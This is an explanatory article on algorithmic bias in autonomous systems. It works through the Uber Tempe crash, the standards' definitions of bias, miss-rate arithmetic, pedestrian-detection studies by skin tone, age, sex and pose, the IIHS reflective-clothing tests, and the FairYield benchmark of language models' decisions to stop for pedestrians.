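# Algorithmic bias in autonomous systems: audits, balanced training data and the limits of fairness metrics

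## What bias means in a machine that acts on its own

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, but delivery robots, care robots and many drones are also autonomous systems. Algorithmic bias in such a system is a systematic difference in how it treats some people or groups compared with others. A car might detect adults at the roadside more reliably than children, or detect both equally well but give way to one group more often than the other.

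Much of the research on algorithmic bias developed around lending, hiring and criminal justice, where a program scores people and an institution acts on the score. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) describes an extra worry about machines that move among people: there may be no human in the loop to notice a biased output and compensate for it.

### From a person at the kerb to the brakes

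When a driverless car approaches a person standing at a kerb, its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the scene. Detection software picks the person out from the background and assigns a class, such as pedestrian or cyclist. Prediction software estimates where the person will be over the next few seconds. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, and the brakes and steering carry out the plan. The driverless-taxi company Waymo (2024) similarly describes its cars as perceiving road users, predicting their behaviour and planning a route in real time.

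The steps are less separate than they used to be. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large learned model in which an encoder merges the sensor data, a vision-language model (which interprets images and text together) helps with rare scenes, and a decoder predicts what other road users will do and proposes the car's path. A separate layer then checks that path. The model still produces a list of objects that engineers can inspect. Without that list, anyone looking for bias could see that the car failed to stop but not which step failed.

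In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then switched between the two several times before briefly settling on a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software dropped her tracking history, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design did not account for people who do that.

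The software placed the woman in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, stopping in time required harder braking than the design allowed. Uber, fearing false alarms, had added a one-second hold on emergency braking and relied on a human operator to step in. The operator was looking down, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Radar detected her early enough for the car to stop, but classification and prediction took up the time it needed to brake. The car was around 110 metres away when radar first detected her. It was travelling at 44 mph, or 19.8 metres per second, and the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. The stopping distance was therefore roughly 19.8² ÷ (2 × 7), or 28 metres, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 metres left and needed nearly 27.

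### Where unequal treatment can enter

The design systematically disadvantaged people crossing away from a crosswalk. Race, age and sex played no part in the NTSB's account, but the same mechanism can disadvantage any group that fits the designers' assumptions badly.

Those assumptions start with the goal. A car trained for quick, smooth journeys will give no weight to how long a pedestrian waits unless engineers include that in the objective. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, lists the choice of what to optimise as a source of bias in its own right.

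Bias can also come from the data. In an example from Danks and London, a company collects its driving data only in Pittsburgh, and the car may learn local driving habits and apply them across the United States. Labels can distort too. Annotators who must label everyone "young" or "old" reduce a continuous trait to two categories, as ISO/IEC points out, and the software learns those categories.

Sensors can also introduce bias by missing some people. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety institute, describes tests suggesting that reflective clothing, which road workers wear so that drivers will see them, can hide people from automatic braking systems. According to Automotive Dive, the institute tested 2023 models from Honda, Mazda and Subaru, and the reflective strips hindered some of the systems but not all.

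Thresholds are easier to overlook as a source of bias. Detection software typically gives each candidate object a score and reports a person when the score passes a threshold, say 0.5. Suppose adults on foot usually score 0.8 and wheelchair users 0.6, because the training images contained few wheelchairs. If rain lowers every score by 0.2, adults on foot still pass at 0.6, but wheelchair users drop to 0.4 and the software stops reporting them, even though the same threshold applies to everyone. Developers often set thresholds by hand, and ISO/IEC warns that a threshold that suited one version of a model can become invalid when the model learns from new data.

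Later in the pipeline, one software component can misinterpret another's output. Danks and London call this interpretation bias. The Uber car seems a fair example because its prediction step treated the label "other", which meant only that the object was unknown, as a reason to expect no movement. Planning adds a different risk if it uses a person's appearance as well as their position. Any earlier delay also increases the distance the car travels before braking. At 30 mph, detecting one group half a second later than another adds about 6.7 metres.

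Finally, bias can come from where and when a system is used. A car that learned to drive in the United States would do badly in Britain, where traffic keeps left, however good its American data were. Automatic braking for pedestrians cuts crashes with them by 27% overall, according to IIHS, but has a negligible effect on dark roads, so people who have to walk at night get little of the benefit.

Danks and London note that a deliberate bias at one stage of a system can offset an unavoidable one at another. For example, a lower detection threshold for small figures could make up for the weaker signal a child gives. This is a good reason to measure bias in the whole system as well as at each stage.

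### How this differs from scoring a loan applicant

Unlike a loan applicant, who receives a decision and can often ask for the reason, a pedestrian at the kerb has agreed to nothing, may not notice that the approaching car has no driver, and receives no written decision to contest.

A lender may have the applicant's age or sex on file, but a car has only images and echoes from its sensors, so any group it assigns to a bystander while driving is a guess from appearance. Such guesses also complicate testing. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, compared vision-language models' stopping decisions on street images with the same models' guesses about each pedestrian. A difference found that way applies to people the model takes to be elderly, for example, whether or not they are.

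These errors can also injure people. ISO/IEC distinguishes between unfair allocation, where a system withholds an opportunity or resource such as a loan, and unfair quality of service, where it works less well for some people than for others. Failing to detect a pedestrian is an example of the second. Lesser harms matter too. People for whom traffic rarely stops lose time, and Yoldas and colleagues note that they may grow impatient and cross through riskier gaps.

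### Wanted and unwanted bias

The engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 7003, its standard on algorithmic bias, in January 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. ISO/IEC uses nearly the same words and adds that "treatment" includes perception, prediction and decision, so failing to detect someone counts as treatment just as much as failing to stop for them.

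Under this definition, bias is not always bad, because a classifier exists to treat some things differently from others. Christopher Clifton, of the working group behind the standard, said in IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias* that removing all bias would leave a system making random decisions, like flipping a coin. Bias is unwanted when it harms people or defeats the system's purpose. Some bias does neither. ISO/IEC gives the example of a self-driving car that regularly mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants but avoids both equally well.

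Extra caution near children is a bias that most people want. A child may dart into the road, so a car that slows more for a child than for an adult is responding to a real difference in risk. Regulators expect such caution. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query raises doubts about whether a 2025 software recall worked, Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

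Ansgar Koene, a former chair of the working group, offers a test in IEEE's article for telling the two sorts apart. If a difference in outputs does not trace back to a difference in the inputs that is relevant to the task, it is probably unwanted. This works well for decisions such as how long a car should wait, where walking speed is relevant and religion is not. It works less well for detection. A child fills fewer pixels than an adult, which is a relevant difference in the input, but a higher miss rate for children is still plainly unwanted because of the harm it causes.

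Danks and London define the term differently, as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. The same car can then be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. People who think a car should count all lives equally in a crash will call one that favours its passengers biased, while people who think passengers may come first will not. The two definitions are compatible in practice. The first identifies a difference in treatment, and under the second, anyone who objects to that difference must name the norm it breaks.

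### Four things that share the name

*Statistical bias* is a consistent offset between an estimate and the true value. Car software that places every pedestrian half a metre too far away is biased in this sense, but the error leaves no one worse off than anyone else.

A *performance gap* is a difference between two groups in how often the system makes a given error. For example, a braking system has a performance gap if it fails to detect road workers in reflective jackets more often than people in plain coats.

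*Decision bias* is a difference in how the system treats people it has detected equally well, caused by who they are or seem to be. In US studies cited by Yoldas and colleagues, human drivers gave way less often to Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer as a result. A car that copied this habit would have decision bias even if it detected every pedestrian perfectly.

*Unlawful discrimination* is a legal finding. It usually depends on a protected characteristic, a trait such as age, sex, race or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A robotaxi firm that programmed its cars to drive past wheelchair users who hailed them would be open to such a finding in many countries. A performance gap might also lead to one, depending on the law and on what the maker could have done about the gap. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2020) criticises technical researchers for often treating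 bias and discrimination as the same thing, or measuring bias without asking whether discrimination has occurred.

### Counting errors in 1,000 cases

Performance gaps rest on counts. Imagine 1,000 moments at which something stands near the kerb. In 100 of them it is a person, and in the other 900 it is a bin, a post or a shadow. A confusion matrix sets what was there against what the software reported (the numbers are invented):

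| | Person there | No person there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports a person | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Software reports no person | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from it:

- The miss rate is the share of real people that the software fails to report: 10 ÷ 100 = 10%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of empty cases that it wrongly reports: 45 ÷ 900 = 5%.
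- Precision is the share of its reports that are correct: 90 ÷ 135 = 67%.
- The base rate is how common people are among the cases: 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%.

The software is right in 945 cases out of 1,000. Suppose the 100 people include 80 adults and 20 children, and the software missed 4 adults and 6 children. Its miss rate is then 5% for adults and 30% for children, a performance gap of 25 percentage points that overall accuracy does not show. With only 20 children, the estimate for them is imprecise, and their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

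When the task is to detect people, an evaluator cannot compare false alarm rates across age groups, because the negative cases are objects such as bins, which have no age. The comparison is possible when the task is to predict whether a person is about to step out, because the negative cases are then people who stay put. The rates that an evaluator can compare across groups therefore depend on which step of the chain is being tested.

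Precision also depends on where the system is used. On a quiet road with only 20 people per 1,000 cases, the same miss rate and false alarm rate give 18 correct reports and 49 false ones, so precision falls from 67% to 27% with no change to the software. An engineer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss more people. Uber faced a similar trade-off when it chose to hold back emergency braking.

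A car's own log contains no entry for a person the car never detected, so computing a miss rate requires a separate count of the people who were there.

### Metrics, audits, standards and laws

A fairness metric is a number, such as the 25-point gap above, that compares a system's outputs or errors across groups or individuals. It does not determine on its own how large a gap is acceptable. A bias audit is a documented examination that uses stated criteria to check a system for unwanted bias. It normally combines several metrics with evidence about the data and the conditions of use.

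A standard sets out an agreed way of doing such work. IEEE 7003, for example, is built around a record called a bias profile. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator requires it. A law binds makers whether or not they have followed a standard, and the authority that enforces it can investigate, fine or order a recall. The school-bus query, for example, concerns vehicle safety, and the regulator did not need a fairness metric to open it.

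## Whether machines detect everyone equally well

Researchers usually measure how often detection software misses people by using recorded images. Annotators draw a box around every pedestrian and label each one based on appearance, for example as a child or an adult. The researchers then run the software on the same images and check whether it also puts a box in roughly the same place.

To decide whether software has detected a person, researchers compare the box it draws with the box the person actually fills. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio known as intersection over union, and usually count the person as detected if the result is above 0.5. Suppose someone fills a box 50 pixels wide, and the software's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share a strip 40 pixels wide and together cover 60, so the ratio is 40 ÷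 60, or 0.67. That counts as a detection at the usual threshold but as a miss at a stricter threshold of 0.75. For an adult half a metre wide, the error is about 10 centimetres.

### Skin tone

The best-known result on skin tone depends heavily on the choice of threshold. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) sorted pedestrians in driving images from New York and the San Francisco area into lighter- and darker-skinned groups, using a scale that a dermatologist devised to predict sunburn. Annotators disagreed too often about small figures, so the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, which left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

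The researchers scored eight detectors on average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or draws boxes where there is no one. At the strict threshold, the detectors averaged 67.1 out of 100 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At the usual threshold, they averaged 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore found people in the two groups about equally well, but placed the boxes less exactly around darker-skinned people. A loose box could still do harm if a car uses it to judge where someone is standing, but failing to detect the person is much worse.

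Wilson and colleagues also looked for other explanations, but leaving out partly hidden people did not close the strict-threshold gap (74.6 against 62.1), and neither did using only daytime images. At night the detector they checked did better on darker-skinned people, but the night images contained only 15 of them. The full group of 100 was also small, and they calculated that a detector's score for it could be off by as much as 17 points. They still put some trust in the pattern because it recurred across models and training runs.

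Li et al. (2023) ran a larger test in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, using eight detectors and 8,311 images from four sets of road scenes. In the first version of the paper, the detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. In the final version, from October 2024, they missed lighter-skinned people 0.44 points more often, with average miss rates of 30.15% for lighter-skinned people and 29.71% for darker-skinned people. The gap between children and adults stayed near 20 points in both versions. Li et al. do not mention the earlier skin-tone figure in the final version's results, discussion or threats to validity, so it is unclear why it changed.

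The old figure still appears in King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), a press release about the first version of the study. It reports a gap of just over 7.5% between lighter- and darker-skinned people and attributes it mainly to training images that show more light-skinned people. It also reports that the bias against darker-skinned people grows in poor light. In the final version, however, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people 3.16 percentage points more often at night, a difference that is not statistically significant.

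Researchers also misreport each other's figures. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites Wilson and colleagues as finding 2.8% lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. The 2.8 points match one detector's result across all times of day, and at night that detector did better on darker-skinned people.

Even the revised average needs some unpacking. These are the miss rates from the final version, in percent:

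| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |

YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which recognise many kinds of object, missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 2.5 points on average. The difference was statistically significant for three of them. The other four detectors, which specialise in pedestrians, missed darker-skinned people 1.6 points more often on average, with no significant differences. But they also missed more than half of all the people in the skin-tone comparison, too many for a car to rely on such a detector alone.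 The overall average of 0.44 is close to zero partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. It also gives the pedestrian detectors the same weight as detectors that miss about one person in twenty.

The two studies are also less independent than they look. The final version of Li et al. has skin-tone labels for 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, exactly the numbers that Wilson and colleagues had labelled in their training images, so these are almost certainly the same people.

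Tests on general photographs point the same way as the two road studies. *FACET* (2023) is a benchmark in which annotators rated people's skin on a ten-step scale. On it, the transformer-based detector DETR missed 1.0% of people with the lightest skin and 1.8% of people with the darkest at the usual threshold, and 6.7% and 9.9% at the strict one. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports no significant bias by gender, ethnicity or skin tone in a newer detector, YOLO11, tested on the FACET images and a second labelled collection.

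On present evidence, skin tone makes little difference to whether these detectors find a person who is near and clearly visible, though it may affect how precisely they place the box. Annotators cannot judge skin tone in a figure 60 pixels tall, so the comparison leaves out people who are far away or in deep shadow, who are also the people detectors are most likely to miss.

### Children

The evidence of a gap is much stronger for children. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age and gender labels to 589 pedestrians in a standard set of street photographs and compared 33 detection methods. All of the 24 best methods missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. In percentage points the difference was about 7. (The paper gives it as 0.07 "percentage points", but the rates are fractions of one.)

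The study was small, as Brandão acknowledges. He did all the labelling himself, and the photographs were not taken from cars. Only about 41 of the pedestrians (7%) were children. His significance test treats the detection methods as the sample, so it cannot show whether the result would hold for a different group of children.

Li et al. tested eight detectors on road scenes containing 591 children and 19,524 adults. Two annotators labelled each image, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. All eight missed children more often on all four sets of images, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. To see whether the imbalance in group sizes had produced the gap, the researchers discarded up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap barely changed. This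 check shows only that the figure for adults is stable, because the miss rate for children does not depend on how many adults are in the data.

Choosing the detector with the smallest gap between children and adults can leave more children undetected. In the table above, CSP has the smallest gap, at 12.7 points, but it misses half of the children. Cascade R-CNN has a gap of 21.4 points and misses children five times as often as adults, yet it finds 73% of the children. Brandão noticed the same thing in his data, where the best detector missed children nearly twice as often as adults but still found more children than the runner-up did.

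*FACET* shows no such gap. A version of Faster R-CNN missed 1.7% of people in the "younger" group, 2.0% in the middle group and 1.5% in the older group. This is weak evidence against the road studies, because "younger" does not mean "child" and a person in an ordinary photograph is often easier to detect than a pedestrian on the far side of a junction.

### Women after dark

The detectors that Li et al. tested missed men and women about equally often by day, at 17.24% and 17.32%. At night the rates rose to 33.20% for men and 36.57% for women, and six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often. The miss rate for children rose from 41.25% by day to 63.20% at night.

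It is not clear why darkness should matter more for women. Women are shorter on average, and those in the images may have been wearing different clothes or walking in different places. Most of the night images also came from a different collection than the day images. Li et al. did not vary these factors separately, so their result shows a gap in these images, but not that the detectors respond to sex itself.

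### Separating group membership from everything else

Height and clothing may be confounders, meaning that they differ between the groups and affect detection in their own right. Suppose a detector misses 40% of small figures and 5% of large ones, whatever their age, and that 80% of children but only 20% of adults appear small in the images. It will then miss 33% of children (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5) and 12% of adults (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5). The gap is 21 points, about as large as the real one, even though age has no effect of its own. An evaluator can check for this by comparing children with adults of the same apparent size, which makes the gap in this example disappear.

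Neither study on children fully controls for size. Brandão used only nearby, mostly unobstructed pedestrians, which reduces the effect of size but does not remove it, because a child still looks smaller than an adult at the same distance. Li et al. plotted the sizes of the bounding boxes and found that both children and undetected pedestrians tend to have small ones. Size is therefore a plausible cause of the detection gap between children and adults, but the plots do not show how much of the gap it explains.

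Pose and occlusion (being partly hidden) can also affect detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured both in 194,909 pedestrians filmed from cars in 31 European cities. Annotators had already recorded which way each person was facing, the position of 17 points on the body, such as knees and elbows, and whether each point was hidden. The researchers used these points to work out whether a person's legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent. They then ran eight detectors, including recent YOLOv12 models, and counted a detection only if its confidence score was at least 0.25.

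On average, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart, who were mostly walking. They missed people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow, and people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. The last gap is worrying because a pedestrian seen from the side is often crossing the road. Hidden body parts had a larger effect, which matters for small children because a parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a child. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 points for upper-body joints and 4.7 points for parts of the head.

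Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on figures more than 110 pixels tall to rule out size as the explanation. Every gap kept its direction, and none of the average gaps for pose changed by more than 1.5 points. The studies of children lack this kind of check. The pose study has no labels for age, sex or skin tone, so it cannot show how much of any group's gap comes from pose. But its results make small group gaps hard to interpret. If standing still with legs together makes detection 6.8 points worse, a difference of one or two points between men and women could easily arise because one group happened to be walking more.

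In the same data, the miss rate depended heavily on the confidence threshold. The smaller YOLOv12 model, used as supplied, missed 5.9% of pedestrians when every box it proposed counted, and 62.0% when only boxes with a score of at least 0.75 counted. A miss rate therefore means little unless researchers also report the threshold.

Simulation can separate causes more directly. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, used a driving simulator in which they could choose the pedestrians and change the weather. A researcher can keep the same figure in the same street and change only the skin tone, or only the fog, which isn't possible with real photographs. They found that skin tone and body size both affected how well DETR detected people, to an extent that depended on who else was in the scene. The severity of the weather and the distance from the car mattered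 too.

The researchers also recorded the detector's confidence in each correct detection, because a car may discard low-confidence detections. In heavy fog, the detector sometimes reported pedestrians who were not there, with confidence scores as high as 0.8.

However, simulated skin, cloth and fog may not affect a camera image as the real things do, which is why Li et al. chose not to use generated images. Simulation can separate causes of unequal detection that are mixed together in real photographs, but it is less realistic, so a result that appears in both is stronger evidence than a result from either alone.

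### Whether a gap caused by body size is bias

Under the IEEE 7003 definition, a systematic difference is bias whatever its cause. The gap between children and adults would therefore count as bias even if size explained all of it, meaning that the detector would also miss an adult who looked equally small.

A detector that applies the same rule to adults and children can still detect a child too late for the car to stop. Apparent height shrinks in proportion to distance. As a rough calculation, if a detector can pick out an adult 1.7 metres tall from 60 metres away, it must be within about 39 metres of a child 1.1 metres tall for the child to span the same number of pixels. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 mph, so it can stop for either of them. From 60 mph it needs about 51 metres, so it can stop for the adult but not for the child.

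Human drivers also find small things harder to see, which might count in a maker's favour in judging whether the car is worse than the drivers it replaces. But this does not make the gap unavoidable, because engineers choose the cameras' resolution, the confidence threshold and the car's speed past a school.

Adjusting for size is still useful, because how to fix a gap depends on its cause. If children and adults of equal pixel height are equally easy to detect, adding photographs of children to the training data will probably do little, while sharper cameras or lower speeds should help. If a gap remains at equal height, the detector may not have learned well enough what children look like. Brandão thought both causes were possible. Children are small and often run or bend down, but they are also rare in the photographs, perhaps because many are at school when researchers take them. Evaluators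 should therefore report the unadjusted gap, which is the one children face, and use the adjusted gap to look for causes.

### From research detectors to cars on the road

All of these studies tested publicly available detectors on single camera images. Jie Zhang, who co-wrote *Bias Behind the Wheel*, argued in King's College London's release that the results apply to real cars. Carmakers do not publish the details of their software, she said, but they usually build it on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that it has the same problems.

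That seems too confident. A shared starting point makes shared weaknesses plausible, but a carmaker trains on its own data and may add other sensors. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it less than it affects a camera, and it responds more to shape than to colour. Size still matters, because a child reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult at the same distance. Brandão also warns that lidar data can under-represent some groups, just as photographs can. The Uber crash showed that a car can detect someone by radar in good time and still fail to identify what it has detected.

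A car's detector also has many chances to spot each pedestrian as the car approaches. Suppose it misses an adult in 10% of frames and a child in 40%. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in five frames in a row would be 0.001% for the adult and about 1% for the child. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 1, but the child would be about 1,000 times as likely as the adult to be missed in all five frames. In practice the misses are not independent, because a child who is hard to detect behind a parked car or in a dark coat will probably be hard to detect in the next frame too, so the extra frames help much less.

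Tests of whole cars avoid these guesses, because they measure whether the car slows down. The IIHS tests of reflective clothing, published in January 2025, are a good example. At night, researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy that was crossing the road. They varied what the dummy wore and how brightly lamps lit the crossing, up to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table gives the average reduction in speed with low beams:

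| Car and lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, unlit | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The reflective strips ran along the dummy's limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. Neither car slowed at all for the dummy when it wore them, however bright the lighting. The cars could have detected the dummy at any point in their approach, so this looks like a persistent failure that extra frames do not correct. David Kidd, who carried out the study, thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors, but the cause is unknown.

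The other results in the table show no clear pattern. The jacket improved the Mazda's performance on an unlit road and worsened it under the brightest lamps. The Honda slowed more for white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. Testing at only one light level could have produced almost any ranking of the clothes.

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one, and in that run it still slowed by more than 80%. Equipment already on sale in 2023 could therefore perform well. The Forester's results also mean that findings about one maker's system are weak evidence about another's, which is one more reason to be careful about generalizing from downloaded detectors to cars in general.

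The tests used cars with a human driver and automatic emergency braking, so the results do not transfer directly to driverless taxis with more sensors. The reflective strips were also on black clothing, while real safety gear is usually bright orange or yellow. IIHS uses a child dummy in its standard ratings, but both the child and adult dummies wear a black shirt and blue trousers. The clothing tests used only the adult dummy, so they don't show whether the Subaru would also have stopped for a child in reflective strips.

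## Whether machines treat people equally once they have detected them

A car that has detected a pedestrian at the kerb still has to decide whether to give way. Some researchers now propose leaving such decisions to general-purpose large language models and vision-language models. They hope these models have learned enough common sense from their training data to cope with situations no programmer foresaw. The models may also have learned from this data to copy human drivers, who do not give way to everyone equally.

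### How human drivers behave

The usual evidence on human drivers comes from a field experiment in Portland, Oregon. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent three Black and three white men to a marked crosswalk without traffic lights and timed how long each waited for a driver to stop. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) give the details in an earlier report with the same title. All six men were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore the same grey shirt and khaki trousers. Over 88 crossings, the Black men waited 9.79 seconds on average, 32% longer than the white men, who waited 7.40. About two cars passed a Black man before a driver stopped, compared with about one car for a white man.

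The first driver stopped for 48.8% of the Black men and 55.6% of the white men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the gap came from the drivers behind. The published percentages imply that when the first driver did not stop, at least one more also drove past in about half of the white men's crossings and nearly nine in ten of the Black men's. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may have copied the driver in front.

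Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk, and these men waited at the kerb, so the experiment measured courtesy. Each group had only three men, so some of the difference could also come from how particular men looked or stood. *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2016) describes a similar experiment in Las Vegas. At a crossing in a high-income neighbourhood, more cars passed a Black woman than a white woman when each was already in the road. Being passed while in the road is more dangerous than waiting longer at the kerb, but the experiment compared only one woman of each race.

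*Walking While Black* (Kahn, 2017) reports a follow-up at a Portland junction where the city painted a crosswalk during the study. Before the markings, a car stopped in only about 18% of trials, whoever was waiting. Afterwards drivers stopped more often, but they passed Black men more often than other pedestrians and stopped closer to Black pedestrians than to white ones. The markings therefore exposed a difference in treatment that had been invisible when hardly anyone stopped. Kahn suggests flashing beacons, which leave drivers less discretion.

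### Changing only the description of the pedestrian

Yoldas and colleagues built a benchmark called FairYield to find out whether general-purpose models also give way to pedestrians unequally. They tested language models on pairs of scenarios that differ only in how they describe the pedestrian.

The researchers selected 3,346 photographs, taken from cars, that each showed a lone pedestrian close to the car and about to cross. A vision-language model described each scene in at most five sentences. The researchers then deleted mentions of the pedestrian's gender and dropped descriptions that revealed the need to stop, which left 3,157. To each of these they added a personal characteristic, such as "female", "Muslim" or "wheelchair user", which produced 44,198 scenarios for disability alone. A language model then decided whether the car should stop in each scenario. If its answer changes between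 two versions of a scene, the added words must have changed it. Counterfactual fairness, a formal definition of fairness, builds on a similar comparison.

| Model | Median stop rate across groups | Notable differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | about 70% | 10% for "paralysed"; 61% for women, 92% with no gender given |
| Llama-3.1 | almost 100% | 95% for "paralysed", at least 99.6% for every other disability label |
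| Mistral | almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men; lower for some age and disability groups |
| GPT-4o | almost 100% | about 0.5 points lower for some religions than for "Jewish" |

Qwen-3 would have driven on in nine out of ten scenes where a pedestrian described as paralysed was about to step in front of the car. All four models stopped less often for this group than for others. One possible reason is that the text describes someone moving into the road and then adds that the person is paralysed, so a model might predict that they will stay where they are. The failure to stop would then be partly a prediction error. Such an error cannot explain why Qwen-3 also stopped less often for women, or for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD.

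The near-perfect scores of the other three models are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they appear, because every scene shows someone about to cross. A model that always answered "yes" would stop for everyone and show no bias. Such a model would also brake for people waiting at a bus stop, which the test does not measure.

Some of the statistically significant differences are tiny. GPT-4o's half-percentage-point gap between religions amounts to about 16 scenes out of 3,157. With so many pairs of groups to compare, some gaps will look significant by chance, but Qwen-3's gaps for disability and gender are far too large to be explained that way.

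The size of the gaps also depends on how the researchers turned probabilities into decisions. They counted whichever answer, "yes" or "no", the model gave the higher probability, so a stop rate can exaggerate a small difference in one model and hide a large one in another. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 52% for one pedestrian and 49% for another, its decision changes. If the probabilities are 99% and 55%, the decision stays the same, although the description has had a much larger effect.

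This method also always gives the same answer for the same text. Human drivers vary, so a pedestrian whom one driver ignores may be able to cross when the next one stops. If every car on a street ran the same biased model and read the scene in the same way, none would stop.

### Comparing a model's decisions with its own guesses

Changing one trait is harder in a photograph than in a sentence, so Yoldas and colleagues tested vision-language models with a different method, which they call a self-consistency test. They showed each model 23,812 street images and asked whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for the person to cross safely. When a model answered yes to both, they asked it separately whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's gender, skin tone, religion and other traits most likely were. A model that has judged a stop necessary should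 make the same decision whatever traits it guesses.

The models often did not stop in scenes they had already classified as requiring a stop. In these scenes, the median stop rate across groups was 30% for Qwen-3-VL, 15% for SPHINX, 8% for Qwen-2.5-VL and 1% for LLaVA-NeXT.

The models' decisions also varied with their guesses about people, but in different directions, so the results do not support the idea that models simply copy human prejudice. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it took to have fair white skin and for none it took to have dark skin, which resembles the behaviour of the Portland drivers. SPHINX did the opposite, stopping for 20% of people it took to be Black and 10% of those it took to be white. Qwen-3-VL stopped more often for women than for men (35% against 28%), although Qwen-3, the language model from the same developer, had stopped least often for women.

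The researchers acknowledge that scene context can distort this test. In dim images, a model might label skin "dark" more often and also answer "stop" less often. It would then appear to discriminate by skin tone even if skin tone had no effect on the decision. Some groups may also be very small. SPHINX's stop rate for people it labelled Indian was 21%, the highest of any ethnicity, but did not differ significantly from the others, probably because the model gave few images that label.

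It would be a mistake to read much into LLaVA-NeXT's gaps in particular.

A model that keeps driving in 99% of the scenes it has classified as requiring a stop is unfit to drive, and any differences between groups in its results may not appear in a better model.

### From test answers to real cars

Apart from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, the models in FairYield are small, with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers chose that size partly because larger models are hard to run inside a car. Each model received one description or one still image, with no information about how the scene was changing, and its answer was not sent to a planner or brakes.

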